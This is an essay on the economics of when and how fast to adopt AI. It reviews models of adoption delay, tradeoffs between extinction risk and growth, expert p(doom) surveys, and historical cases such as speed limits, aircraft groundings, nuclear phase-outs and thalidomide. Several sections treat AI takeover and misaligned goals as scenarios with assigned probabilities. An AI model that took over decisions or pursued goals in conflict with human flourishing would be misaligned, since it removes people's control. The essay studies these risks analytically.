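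Surprisingly, faster growth in a new technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. If the technology grows by 3.8% a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years, because the damage from a disaster grows with the technology's capabilities and a short delay matters less when most of the benefits lie far in the future. This result requires the damage in each sector to exceed the sector's output. When the damage is smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner, although adoption should still be gradual.

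Without regulation, companies adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order across sectors. AI-generated disinformation, for example, could be profitable for social media companies and disastrous for democracy. A tax at the same rate in every sector slows adoption but cannot correct the order. A government can correct it by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date and allowing it in the others. Acemoglu and Lensman call this a regulatory sandbox too, and they prove that some version of it is better than no regulation.

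The recommended delays rely heavily on the model's assumption that society learns just as fast when no sector uses the technology as when every sector does. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this assumption by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. That is plausible for flaws that researchers can find in a laboratory, but a society without cars would have learned little about road accidents by waiting.

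They acknowledge that early use might teach people more or increase the danger, and that faster adoption could be best if regulation can prevent misuse. They count damage as lost output, unlike models that put a price on extinction risk.

### Learning from use

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes the opposite, that people discover a harm only by using the technology, and that wider use makes discovery more likely. If a technology has a 20% chance of being harmful and half the economy adopts it, seeing no harm in the first period lowers that chance to 11%. If nobody adopts it, the chance stays at 20%.

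Suppose that full adoption of a technology brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods, but that the technology also causes damage of 30 in each period if it is harmful. If the probability of harm is 40%, full adoption has an expected value of 10 − 0.4 × 30 = −2 in the first period. It also reveals whether the technology is harmful. If it is, society stops using it, and if it isn't, society gains another 10 in the second period. This adds an expected 0.6 × 10 = 6, for a total of 4. Society should therefore adopt the technology at once, despite the expected loss in the first period.

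This works because society can stop using the technology. If adoption is irreversible, it is often best for only part of the economy to adopt at first. With the same benefit and damage, about 58% of the economy should adopt in the first period if the probability of harm is 30%, and about 46% if it is 35%. Without any prospect of learning, everyone should adopt at 30% and nobody at 35%, because the expected damage exceeds the benefit once the probability of harm is above a third. The prospect of learning therefore leads optimists to adopt less at first and pessimists to adopt more.

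Gans compares both kinds of learning with a world in which nobody can learn anything:

| How people learn | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By using the technology | Adopt faster | Optimists adopt more slowly, and pessimists may adopt faster |
| In a laboratory | No change | Optimists adopt more slowly, and pessimists do not change |

Some effects of a product appear only when many people use it, so laboratory tests cannot reveal them. Gans points out that a social media algorithm may seem harmless in a short test but change people's behaviour once it is widespread. But his argument for learning from use assumes that damage is proportional to use and that society can respond to what it learns. He has in mind harms such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks. Faster adoption is a very dangerous way to learn if the first visible harm could be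 a catastrophe.

Many tests fall between the laboratory and the market. In 2023 the economists João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles studied *beta testing*, in which a developer tests a system before releasing it widely, and compared its value to developers with its value to society. According to Gans, the kind of testing they studied reveals harms without any adoption. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) class the 2023 paper as a model of learning by use. Whether a small test can reveal the effects of widespread use matters more than which label fits.

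### Limits that work whatever the company learns

In the models so far, the regulator knows how people learn about the technology. In practice the company developing it often learns first, and it may want to continue when society would prefer it to stop. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, model a regulator who doesn't know what the company will discover, how quickly, or whether it will discover anything. The company learns only by scaling up, and it cannot undo what it has developed. They look for the rule with the best *worst-case guarantee*, meaning the best result when the company's way of learning is the worst possible one for society.

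The best rule combines a fixed fee with a hard limit on scale. Because the fee doesn't rise as the company scales up, the company stops below the limit only if it becomes pessimistic about the technology. Society is more cautious than the company, so it would also want to stop then. A tax that rises with scale could make the company abandon a technology worth continuing.

The hard limit guards against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism. Each month without a disaster may make the company just confident enough to carry on, although society would stop with the same evidence. Without a hard limit, worst-case losses can be unlimited. But the limit also stops a company with excellent evidence of safety, because the regulator cannot tell strong optimism from weak. If the regulator also learns, it can adjust the limit.

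Their 2026 paper combines learning from use with learning by waiting. Scaling up shows what a larger system does, but some side effects appear only after years. In this model, the best rule is an *adaptive speed limit*, a cap on how far the company may scale up by each date, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. For example, the regulator might let a company run 1,000 agents this year and plan to allow 5,000 next year, but keep the cap at 1,000 if monitoring finds serious problems. The company may always go more slowly. To set the cap, the regulator works out how fast it would scale up the technology if it were in control and had only its own information.

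Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no rule in their model has a better worst-case guarantee than the speed limit. If the company knows only what the regulator knows, the speed limit works as well as direct control by the regulator. If the company knows more and decides to go slower than the limit, society also benefits, because the company has less reason than society to be cautious.

Among the rules with this guarantee, the speed limit is also the only one that the regulator would never have a reason to replace halfway through, if the number of possible scales is finite. This matters because a company that expects the regulator to change a rule later may ignore the rule or try to manipulate it.

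Going slowly also gives people time to make a technology safer. Koh and Sanguanmoo extend the model to a dangerous technology that may become safe over time, and is less likely to do so at a larger scale. An adaptive speed limit is still the best rule. But the result depends on several assumptions:

| Assumption | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The company knows at least as much as the regulator | It may go too slowly because it lacks reassuring evidence that the regulator has |
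| The company gains when society gains and loses when society loses, though not equally | A company that profits from harm may speed up on bad news and slow down on good news |
| Nobody can reverse the scaling | Scaling up quickly to learn becomes less dangerous, as in Gans's reversible case |
| The regulator can measure the scale and enforce the cap | The company can exceed the cap in secret |
| There is only one company | A rival outside the regulator's reach can overtake the company that obeys |

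The last two are especially doubtful for AI, since developers compete across borders and people can copy software.

Even when all the assumptions hold, a rule with the best worst-case guarantee may not have the best average result. A regulator who understood how companies learn might do better with a different rule. The guarantee is also only as good as what the regulator could achieve alone, so a regulator who knows little may have to set a very low cap.

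The theorem doesn't specify where the cap should be, and Koh and Sanguanmoo leave that to democratic debate. In June 2026 they wrote that a 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments looked premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and scaling had taught people a great deal. The attack on Hugging Face came the following month. An adaptive limit is meant to respond to such evidence, but how far it should tighten depends on how much the attack reveals about the danger from larger systems.

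## Models of how much catastrophic risk the benefits can justify

The models of waiting take the size of a disaster as given. If the disaster could be human extinction, someone has to decide how much faster growth, or how many cured diseases, would justify a 1% chance of it. Economists have studied this tradeoff with the methods they use to value road safety. Their estimates of the extinction risk that the benefits could justify range from about 2% to well over 30%. Much of that range comes from different assumptions about what people value rather than from disagreement about AI.

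### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines an AI that raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year but has a fixed chance of killing everyone each year it runs. Society chooses how long to run it.

To compare AI's risk of killing everyone with its economic gain, Jones starts from what Americans already pay for safety. US policymakers value a life at around $10 million, or about $250,000 a year for a 40-year-old with 40 years left. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six times a year's consumption. A 1% chance that the AI kills everyone in the next year is therefore equivalent to losing 6% of that year's consumption. This is less than the 10% gain from running the AI, so society should run it. At a 2% chance, the equivalent loss is 12%, which exceeds the gain, so society should never switch it on.

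In general, let *g* be the growth rate, *δ* the yearly chance of extinction and *v* the value of a year of life divided by yearly consumption. Society should continue as long as

*g* > *δ* × *v*.

As people get richer, *v* rises, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money. With a yearly risk of 1%, society should stop when *v* reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value.

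| γ | Growth in consumption before stopping | Years of running the AI | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55-fold | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 57% | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.4 | 2% |

When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same value, so the benefit of getting richer has no limit. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. On Jones's scale, a year of life is then worth 6 at today's average American consumption and 7 with unlimited consumption. However rich AI made people, their lives would be at most a sixth better than they are now, whereas extinction would take away the full value of their lives.

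Jones finds γ values of 1 or below unappealing, because they imply that society should accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. Most estimates of γ are also above 1, but they come from how people save and insure themselves, which is weak evidence about how they would value being 55 times richer.

Jones also points out that poor people would accept more risk than rich people. If γ is 2, someone who consumes half the American average should accept a yearly risk of up to 4% for 10% growth, but the average American should accept only about 1.7%. A limit that suits rich countries might therefore be too strict for poor ones, provided the poor receive their share of the growth.

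### Why longer lives change the answer

Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble. Society either adopts the AI, with some chance that everyone dies at once, or keeps 2% growth and a life expectancy of 100 years. The AI brings either 10% growth or a *singularity*, here meaning immediate infinite consumption. It may also halve the death rate, raising life expectancy to 200 years. The table gives the highest chance of extinction at which adoption is still worthwhile.

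| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Singularity | Singularity and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2 or 3, infinite wealth barely raises the acceptable risk, but longer lives raise it greatly. Extra years of life do not lose value as extra consumption does, and they are the same kind of good that extinction takes away. When γ is 2, halving the death rate would justify an extinction risk of about 26%, even if growth stayed at 2%.

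When Jones gives the distant future more weight, the acceptable risk for a singularity falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if the AI brings only wealth, with γ at 2. But if the AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too. This second result depends on the assumption that a larger total of years lived is better, whoever lives them, which many philosophers reject.

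The medical benefits therefore matter at least as much as the growth, but Jones assumes them without estimating them. If a safer system could find most of the same cures, perhaps somewhat later, society should compare the dangerous AI with that system, not with a world that makes no medical progress.

Jones leaves out safety research and the option of waiting for it. He also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, though he acknowledges that many people feel it is worse. If they are right, the acceptable risks are lower.

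### What people would pay to remove the risk

The same methods can show how much society should spend to make AI safer. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) calculates that if a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of American output per head. Spread over 20 years, that is $5,000 a year. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of its output during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

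Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a similar conclusion in a model where the danger can also appear later. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes human extinction or something comparable. They break it into four probabilities:

- *p*₁: AI that can do all economically valuable work arrives.
- *p*₂: such an AI takes over the most important decisions.
- *p*₃: its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start.
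- *p*₄: its goals are good at first, but it cannot correct them when circumstances change.

The total is then

*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ + *p*₁ × *p*₂ × (1 − *p*₃) × *p*₄.

Someone who puts each probability at 50% gets a total of about 19%, while someone who is sure that such an AI will arrive, and puts the other probabilities at 30%, 30% and 50%, gets about 20%. These two people should not necessarily choose the same policy, because they disagree about how likely the benefits are.

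Growiec and Prettner find that society should pay a great deal to remove the risk, even if it is low. If nobody can remove it completely, society may do better not to build the AI at all. Only the second conclusion depends on γ being above 1. In a calculation with Jones's figures, people with a γ of 2 should be willing to give up 37.5% of their consumption permanently to remove a 10% chance of extinction. People with a γ of 1, who would gamble their lives for great wealth, should be willing to give up 45%.

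Willingness to pay is only an upper limit on sensible spending, since it would be a waste to spend 37.5% of consumption on research that removed none of the risk. Growiec and Prettner also assume that growth can explode only if AI takes over the main decisions, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold it back. If people could stay in charge and still get most of the growth, giving up AI would be a much worse option than it looks in their model.

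### Counting the people who die during a delay

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and a powerful enough AI might prevent most of those deaths. This possibility is central to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument for limiting delay in building "superintelligence", his word for AI far more capable than people. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares building it to risky heart surgery on a patient who will otherwise die.

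His simplest model asks what would maximise the life expectancy of people alive today. They have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Let *x* be the chance that launching it kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%.

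This figure is the risk at which average lifespan breaks even, which is different from how much risk people ought to accept. It also depends on the assumption of 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the break-even risk would be 33%. With the 1,400 years unchanged, it would be 83% if people valued long lives less than proportionally, say by the square root of their length.

Bostrom's more detailed models let society wait while safety research reduces the risk. In a simplified version, suppose a launch today would have a 50% chance of killing everyone, and people otherwise have a 2.5% chance of dying each year. If research cuts the risk by a tenth every year, they should wait about nine years, by which time it has fallen to 19%. If research halves the risk every year, they should wait four years. If research cuts it by only 1% a year, they should launch at once, because more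 people would die during the wait than the lower risk would save. In most of Bostrom's own cases, the best delay is also less than ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow.

He would often prefer to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully, and he warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

The most serious objection to Bostrom's analysis is that it counts only people who are alive today. Extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing, and they have a much stronger interest in a safe launch than in an early one. If the initial risk is 50% and falls by a tenth every year, someone who cares only about humanity's survival, and who thinks other causes have a 0.1% chance of ending it each year, should wait about 38 years instead of nine. Bostrom argued in 2003 that from this impersonal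 point of view, even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely.

In an opening note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom explains that he had planned to analyse the impersonal view too but left it out because the paper was already too long. A critic on LessWrong predicted that people would cite the paper as vague support for going faster. Someone who appears to be Bostrom replied that, all things considered, he doesn't endorse the paper's way of counting, but that it may be part of a more plausible view, so its implications are worth knowing. That is a fair reason to study it separately, but it also means that nobody should use the result alone to set a date for superintelligence.

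In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as an argument for rushing and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. The model doesn't support rushing in every case, but its results may tempt the decision-makers. Damon Binder noticed this problem in a similar model in his 2021 *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*. He was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and worried that it would be rational for selfish people who wanted to live longer to accept even more.

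### A monthly ceiling and a deadline

Both Jones and Bostrom ask whether a given risk is worth taking. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a regulator can keep the risk below a chosen level without falling too far behind a rival. He works with the *hazard rate*, the chance per month that a catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet, and divides it into two parts:

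- *State hazard* comes from having a model in use. It builds up with every month, because each month gives the model more opportunities to do harm.
- *Step hazard* comes from advancing to a stronger model, whose properties nobody knows yet. It depends on how far developers advance, not on how fast.

Slowing development spreads the same advance over more months. This adds state hazard, which accumulates over time, but leaves step hazard, which comes from the advance itself, unchanged. A steady slowdown therefore makes catastrophe more likely if safety research achieves nothing. In Gan's main example, limiting research so that development takes a year longer would raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

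The example covers the period from AI that can automate software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance that people permanently lose control. The regulator promises that the total hazard will never exceed about 5% a month, or 1.6% for each of three companies, and that no milestone will arrive more than 12 months late, because a longer delay could let a rival catch up.

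Without any safety research, the final model's state hazard would be 57 times the ceiling, so research has to halve it almost six times. If a company put all its computing power into safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, and reaching the ceiling would take about 17 months. The deadline allows 30 months, but the company also has to develop the models in that time. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, the company can't keep both promises under any policy.

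His solution is for the company to put all its computing power into safety research for a year and then follow the original development schedule. Computing power quadruples during that year, so the schedule now needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can stay on safety research. The company keeps both promises if the research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At 69%, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, against 75% in the full-speed example. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, but the loss comes early, since they receive no services for the first 30 months.

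These inputs are forecasters' judgments. The AI Futures Project supplied the 75% and guessed that a system of outside safety assessments would reduce it to about 40%. Gan treats that system as a one-year pause and infers from this reduction that each month of normal safety research removes 8.3% of all later hazard. Nobody has measured this rate. The 8% figure therefore follows from the forecasters' combined guesses and would change if they guessed differently.

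The model also assumes that what researchers learn from today's systems will protect them from stronger ones. If half of that knowledge became useless as systems grew stronger, Gan's policy would fail at the assumed productivity.

A monthly ceiling may also sound safer than it is. A hazard that stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months would result in a 77% chance of catastrophe. Gan gets a total of 8% because the hazard is far below the ceiling for most of that time. A regulator who wanted to limit the total chance would do better to cap it directly.

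The case for safety research remains even if the starting risk is smaller. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) considers moving some computing power from customers to safety research while development continues at full speed. This would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% for someone who starts with a lower estimate.

### Where the probabilities come from

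All these probabilities rest on opinion because there are no past extinctions caused by AI to count. Katja Grace and colleagues conducted the largest survey in autumn 2023, questioning 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. In the same period, the Forecasting Research Institute published the results of a tournament in which AI experts and *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record of forecasting ordinary political and economic questions, spent months debating such risks. Growiec and Prettner also cite the forecasting site Metaculus, and Gan cites a group of forecasters called Samotsvety.

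| Who answered | What they estimated | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 5% |
| AI researchers, with a different wording | People's inability to control AI causes the same outcome | Median 10% |
| AI experts in the tournament | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Median 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Median 0.38% |
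| Metaculus users | Extinction or near-extinction by 2100 from any cause | Mean 5%, about 3 points of it from AI |
| Samotsvety | A misaligned AI takes over by 2100 | 25% |

The wording of the question affects the answers. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it cannot be more likely than the broader outcome. Yet researchers who answered the narrower question gave a median estimate twice as high. Estimates also varied widely. The mean answers in Grace's survey were between about 14% and 19%, far above the medians, because a minority gave very high estimates. About 15% of the researchers contacted took part, and they answered before AI agents were in wide use.

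Estimates by famous individuals vary even more, from below 0.01% for the AI researcher Yann LeCun to above 95% for the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Growiec and Prettner take these from a list kept by PauseAI, which campaigns to halt AI development. They list Hinton's estimate as about 50%, although he has given 10% to 20% elsewhere. Such lists combine estimates for different outcomes and dates, and leave out people who refuse to give a number.

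### Whether to use such numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of the probability of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy, because there are no past cases and no accepted theory from which to calculate the probability. A forecaster's good record on elections doesn't make these estimates much more reliable, because nobody can check whether the same forecaster is good at estimating very small probabilities.

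The answers may depend on what people have read. In 2025 Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. Growiec and Prettner cite his finding that part of the disagreement comes from how familiar people are with the arguments about AI safety. That could mean the unworried experts have missed something important, or that the arguments mostly attract people who already find them convincing.

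Supporters of using numerical estimates reply that a decision made without stating a probability still assumes one. In Jones's case where AI brings 10% growth but does not lengthen lives, and γ is 2, adopting the AI makes sense only if the chance of extinction is below 4.9%. A minister who adopts it without giving a number is acting as if the chance were below 4.9%, and one who refuses it is assuming a higher chance. Stating this assumption would be better, because others could then challenge it.

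This reply holds for choices between two options. But the minister is committed only to a range, not a precise estimate, and some policies make sense across nearly all of it. Gan finds that safety research must be at least 57% as productive as assumed, and this threshold stays the same if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% or 5% instead of 75%, as long as the ceiling is lowered in proportion. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly prefer measures that help whether or not the danger is real.

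The median risk estimate in Grace's survey, 5%, is almost exactly at Jones's cut-off of 4.9%. The averages of 14% to 19% are well above it, and expected value depends on the average if every respondent is equally credible. But if AI would also halve the death rate, the cut-off rises to 29%, which is above the averages too. The comparison is rough because the researchers were not considering a single decision to adopt AI, and their estimates also covered disempowerment. Still, someone who trusts both the survey and the model would learn more from a good estimate of AI's medical benefits than from another survey of the risk.

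### When the worst outcomes dominate

All these calculations put a finite value on catastrophe. In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman analyzed climate change without such a limit. There is too little data to rule out extreme warming, so the probability of outcomes shrinks only slowly as the outcomes get more severe. He proved that under common economic assumptions, the value of protecting future consumption is then infinite, a result he called the *dismal theorem*.

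For example, if γ is 2, an extra unit of consumption is worth four times as much each time consumption halves. Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of halving consumption, a 0.5% chance of cutting it to a quarter, a 0.25% chance of cutting it to an eighth, and so on. Each outcome is half as likely as the one before but makes an extra unit four times as valuable, so it adds twice as much to the unit's expected value, and the total grows without limit. People should then give up nearly everything today to guarantee themselves a single unit of consumption after the disaster. If each further halving were only a tenth as likely as the last, the total would be small.

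William Nordhaus objected that the result depends on assuming that losses become infinitely bad as consumption approaches zero. On that assumption, society should spend almost all its income to remove even a tiny chance of extinction, which nobody does. The same reasoning would apply to asteroids, pandemics and every other such threat, and society can't spend almost all its income on each of them. Robert Pindyck added that if there is a limit on how bad a loss can be, a probability that falls slowly as outcomes get more extreme need not justify more spending than one that falls quickly.

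Weitzman accepted that there must be a limit in practice, but he pointed out that the answer depends heavily on where it is. In the example, if the worst possible outcome leaves people with about a thousandth of today's consumption, a guaranteed unit after the disaster is worth about 42 units today. If the worst outcome leaves them with a millionth, it is worth about 42,000. No survey or experiment can determine the right limit.

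Jones keeps the loss from extinction finite by giving death a value of zero and valuing life at what Americans pay to avoid small risks, though this leaves out any loss beyond the deaths themselves. When γ is 1 or less, however, the benefits of a singularity have no upper limit in his model, so they justify any risk short of certain extinction.

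## What happened when technologies were restricted, or were not

Regulators have grounded whole fleets of aircraft after a crash, and Britain has twice reversed its policy on whether cars need a speed limit. These cases count against what people who make the argument from ordinary accidents often assume, that society doesn't halt a technology just because it kills people. Some restrictions probably caused more deaths than they prevented, and governments ignored other dangers for decades.

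### Red flags and speed limits

Marc Andreessen, an investor who sits on the board of Meta, wrote in 2023 that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths. He has compared resistance to AI with Britain's nineteenth-century "red flag" laws, which required someone carrying a flag to walk in front of a motor vehicle. The economist John Quiggin disputes the comparison on the blog Crooked Timber. He notes that Parliament made these laws for steam engines that moved from farm to farm, mainly because the engines might scare horses. It dropped the flag requirement in 1878, several years before Karl Benz built the first petrol car.

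Quiggin is right about the flag, but the 1878 act still required someone to walk ahead of the engine, and the speed limit stayed at 4 miles per hour in the country and 2 in towns. Petrol cars were subject to these rules until 1896. Quiggin adds that England had at most a few dozen cars by then, which suggests that the rules did little damage, but the rules may be one reason there were so few, since hardly anyone would buy a car limited to walking pace. So Andreessen's example is better than Quiggin allows, at least for the last year or two before the repeal.

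Later events support Andreessen's case much less. Parliament replaced the old rules with a limit of 14 miles per hour, soon raised it to 20, and abolished it in 1931, when most drivers were already ignoring it. In 1934 cars killed more than 7,000 people. About 70% of them were pedestrians and cyclists, and barely one household in ten owned a car, so many of the victims had gained little from cars. In 1935 a limit of 30 miles per hour came into force in built-up areas. Police enforced it with unmarked cars and issued more than 75,000 speeding fines in the first calendar year, and road deaths fell by more than 10%.

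Britain also introduced a compulsory driving test in 1935, so the speed limit doesn't deserve all the credit. The early 1930s were also not quite the "motoring anarchy" that Quiggin describes, because the act that abolished the earlier speed limit also required drivers to insure themselves against injuring other people. Decades of further measures, such as roundabouts, safer cars and better training, have helped bring British road deaths below 2,000 a year. By Quiggin's figures, deaths per kilometre have fallen by around 99%. Most of these measures restricted how people drove or what carmakers could sell, but people still drove far more than before.

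Removing the speed limit was a mistake that Britain could correct within about four years, because the deaths were easy to count and drivers could slow down as soon as the law required it.

### Grounding aircraft

In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told pilots how to respond to the suspected fault but let the aircraft keep flying. Its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. In March 2019 another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. China grounded the aircraft first, and the FAA followed two days later, after satellite data showed that the two flights had moved in similar ways.

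In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor caused software to push the aircraft's nose down. The FAA lifted its ban in November 2020, after Boeing changed the software to compare two sensors. The agency also required pilots to train in a simulator. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* blames the crashes on pressure to catch up with Airbus, which led Boeing to hide the aircraft's limitations.

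The FAA moved faster in November 2025, when a UPS MD-11 cargo plane lost its left engine during take-off in Louisville, Kentucky. The crash killed 15 people, according to AirlineGeeks' *FedEx Resumes MD-11 Flights*. Within days, before it knew why the engine had come off, the FAA grounded every MD-11. Bloomberg's *FAA Says Cause of UPS Jet’s Engine, Pylon Detachment Under Probe* (2025) quotes the agency's judgement that the same condition was "likely to exist" in other jets of the type. Investigators then found fatigue cracks in a part that joins the engine to the wing. The FAA lifted the ban in May 2026 on condition that airlines replace a structural component before each aircraft flies again, according to FreightWaves' *FAA clears grounded MD-11s for return to service*.

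People disagreed about how long the MD-11 cargo plane should stay grounded after a deadly UPS crash in Louisville. In April, Congressman McGarvey (2026) asked the FAA to ground it permanently. The safety expert Jeff Guzzetti, quoted in *MD-11 Cargo Planes Return to Air After Deadly UPS Crash in Louisville*, was surprised that the return took six months, because investigators had identified the main problems quickly. UPS retired its MD-11s. According to AVweb's *FedEx Resumes MD-11 Operations*, FedEx resumed flights and plans to keep flying the plane until 2032, and the grounding could cost the company up to $175 million.

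These groundings show that regulators can halt a technology after accidents, although each grounding applied to one aircraft model rather than all of aviation. Passengers and parcels could travel on other aircraft in the meantime, so a mistaken restriction would have done fairly little harm. The engineers also had a definite fault to look for. A developer can withdraw an AI model from its own servers as quickly as the FAA can ground a plane, but the model may have no faulty part to replace, as the aircraft did.

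### Closing nuclear plants in Japan and Germany

After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan halted all its nuclear power stations and burned more fossil fuel instead, which made electricity more expensive. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, found that people responded to the higher prices by using less energy, and that more of them died in very cold weather as a result. They estimated that these extra deaths outnumbered the deaths from the accident.

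This comparison is relevant even though halting the reactors could only prevent future accidents. If the halt killed more people than the accident did, it took more lives than it would have saved even if it was certain to prevent another accident of the same size. Its defenders would have to argue that the next accident could have been much worse. That argument isn't absurd, because during the crisis the Japanese government considered a scenario in which people might have to leave Tokyo.

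The result depends partly on which deaths one attributes to the accident, because radiation has killed very few people so far, while the evacuation killed many, most of them elderly. Higher electricity prices caused the extra winter deaths, so subsidised heating might have prevented some of them without restarting any reactors.

Germany closed about half its nuclear capacity in 2011. In *The private and external costs of Germany’s nuclear phase-out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) compared the phase-out with a simulated Germany in which the reactors kept running. They used hourly data from 2010 to 2019 to train a model that predicts how much electricity each power plant produces under given conditions, such as demand and fuel prices.

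A study of Germany's nuclear phaseout found that mainly coal and imports replaced the lost nuclear electricity, even after allowing for faster investment in renewables. It estimated the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. This figure is sensitive to the method. The 2019 version of the paper estimated about $12 billion a year, and the Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year* took its headline from that version.

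Deschenes (2022), in *Out of phase*, acknowledges that the benefits of closing reactors are hard to measure because they consist of avoided accidents and avoided waste storage. A rough calculation gives an idea of their size. By 2011 the world's reactors had run for a combined 15,000 years or so, with two catastrophic accidents, at Chernobyl and Fukushima. At that rate, ten reactors would have one such accident every 750 years. If each accident cost €200 billion, roughly the official estimate for Fukushima, preventing them would be worth about €270 million a year. That is less than a tenth of the lowest estimate of the phase-out's cost.

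The calculation leaves out waste and relies on an accident rate based on only two events. Even so, at that rate an accident would have to cost more than €2 trillion for the phase-out to break even. Yet 81% of respondents in a 2015 survey supported the phase-out. Deschenes suggests that Germans remember the fear after Chernobyl, whereas it is hard to trace a particular death to a particular coal plant.

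Both countries were responding to a proven danger, so it would be unfair to blame all this on the precautionary principle. If they made a mistake, it was paying too little attention to what would replace the reactors.

### Thalidomide, DES and asbestos

Thalidomide allows a rare comparison between countries that treated the same product differently. A West German company began selling the drug in 1957 and withdrew it in late 1961, after doctors linked it to birth defects. The drug injured more than 10,000 children worldwide. In the United States, the medicines regulator received an application to sell it in 1960, but its reviewer Frances Kelsey kept asking for better evidence of safety. Doctors there gave out trial samples, but the country had fewer than 20 known cases of birth defects from the drug.

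Kelsey had concerns about thalidomide, including reports of nerve damage in adults, but she did not foresee the birth defects. The drug stayed off the market because the company had to show that it was safe and could not satisfy her. A burden of proof on the maker can therefore protect people from dangers that nobody has thought of, which a test of whether a threat is plausible cannot do. But it also delays good drugs, such as the ulcer drug whose slow approval Thierer blames for thousands of deaths. The restriction on thalidomide did not have to be permanent. In 1998 the same regulator approved it for a complication of leprosy, with strict rules to keep it away from pregnant women.

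The best-known collection of such histories is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*. The first volume, published in 2001, examines when the first credible warning of each of 14 hazards came and how the authorities responded. One of the hazards was DES, a drug that American doctors prescribed to pregnant women to prevent miscarriages. A large trial in 1953 found that it didn't work, but doctors kept prescribing it until 1971, when researchers linked it to a rare cancer in the patients' daughters. A ban after the 1953 trial would not have deprived these patients of any benefit.

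The case of asbestos is less clear-cut. The agency dates the first credible warning to 1898, but Britain did not ban the last type until 1999. However, asbestos was an excellent fireproof material, and a complete ban in 1898 might have led to more deaths in fires. The better criticism is that Britain waited until 1931 to regulate the dust in factories, which it could have done much earlier without giving up the material. Because the cancers take decades to appear, asbestos still kills thousands of people in Britain every year.

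The agency thinks the costs of preventive action are easier to see than the harm from doing nothing, because they come sooner and it is clear who pays them. A factory owner knows what it costs to install ventilation, but a worker who breathes in asbestos may not learn of the resulting cancer for another 30 years. This is consistent with the earlier point that mistaken restrictions are harder to see, because that point was about lost benefits rather than the costs of taking action.

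These 14 cases do not show how often credible warnings prove right, because the book's authors started from hazards that had turned out to be real and looked back for the warnings. The book would read much the same whether scientists had issued 20 equally credible warnings in that period or 2,000. The agency did ask industry representatives for examples of precautions that had proved unnecessary, but found none suitable for the first volume. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* reports that the book's authors also tried to judge decisions by the knowledge of the time.

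### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

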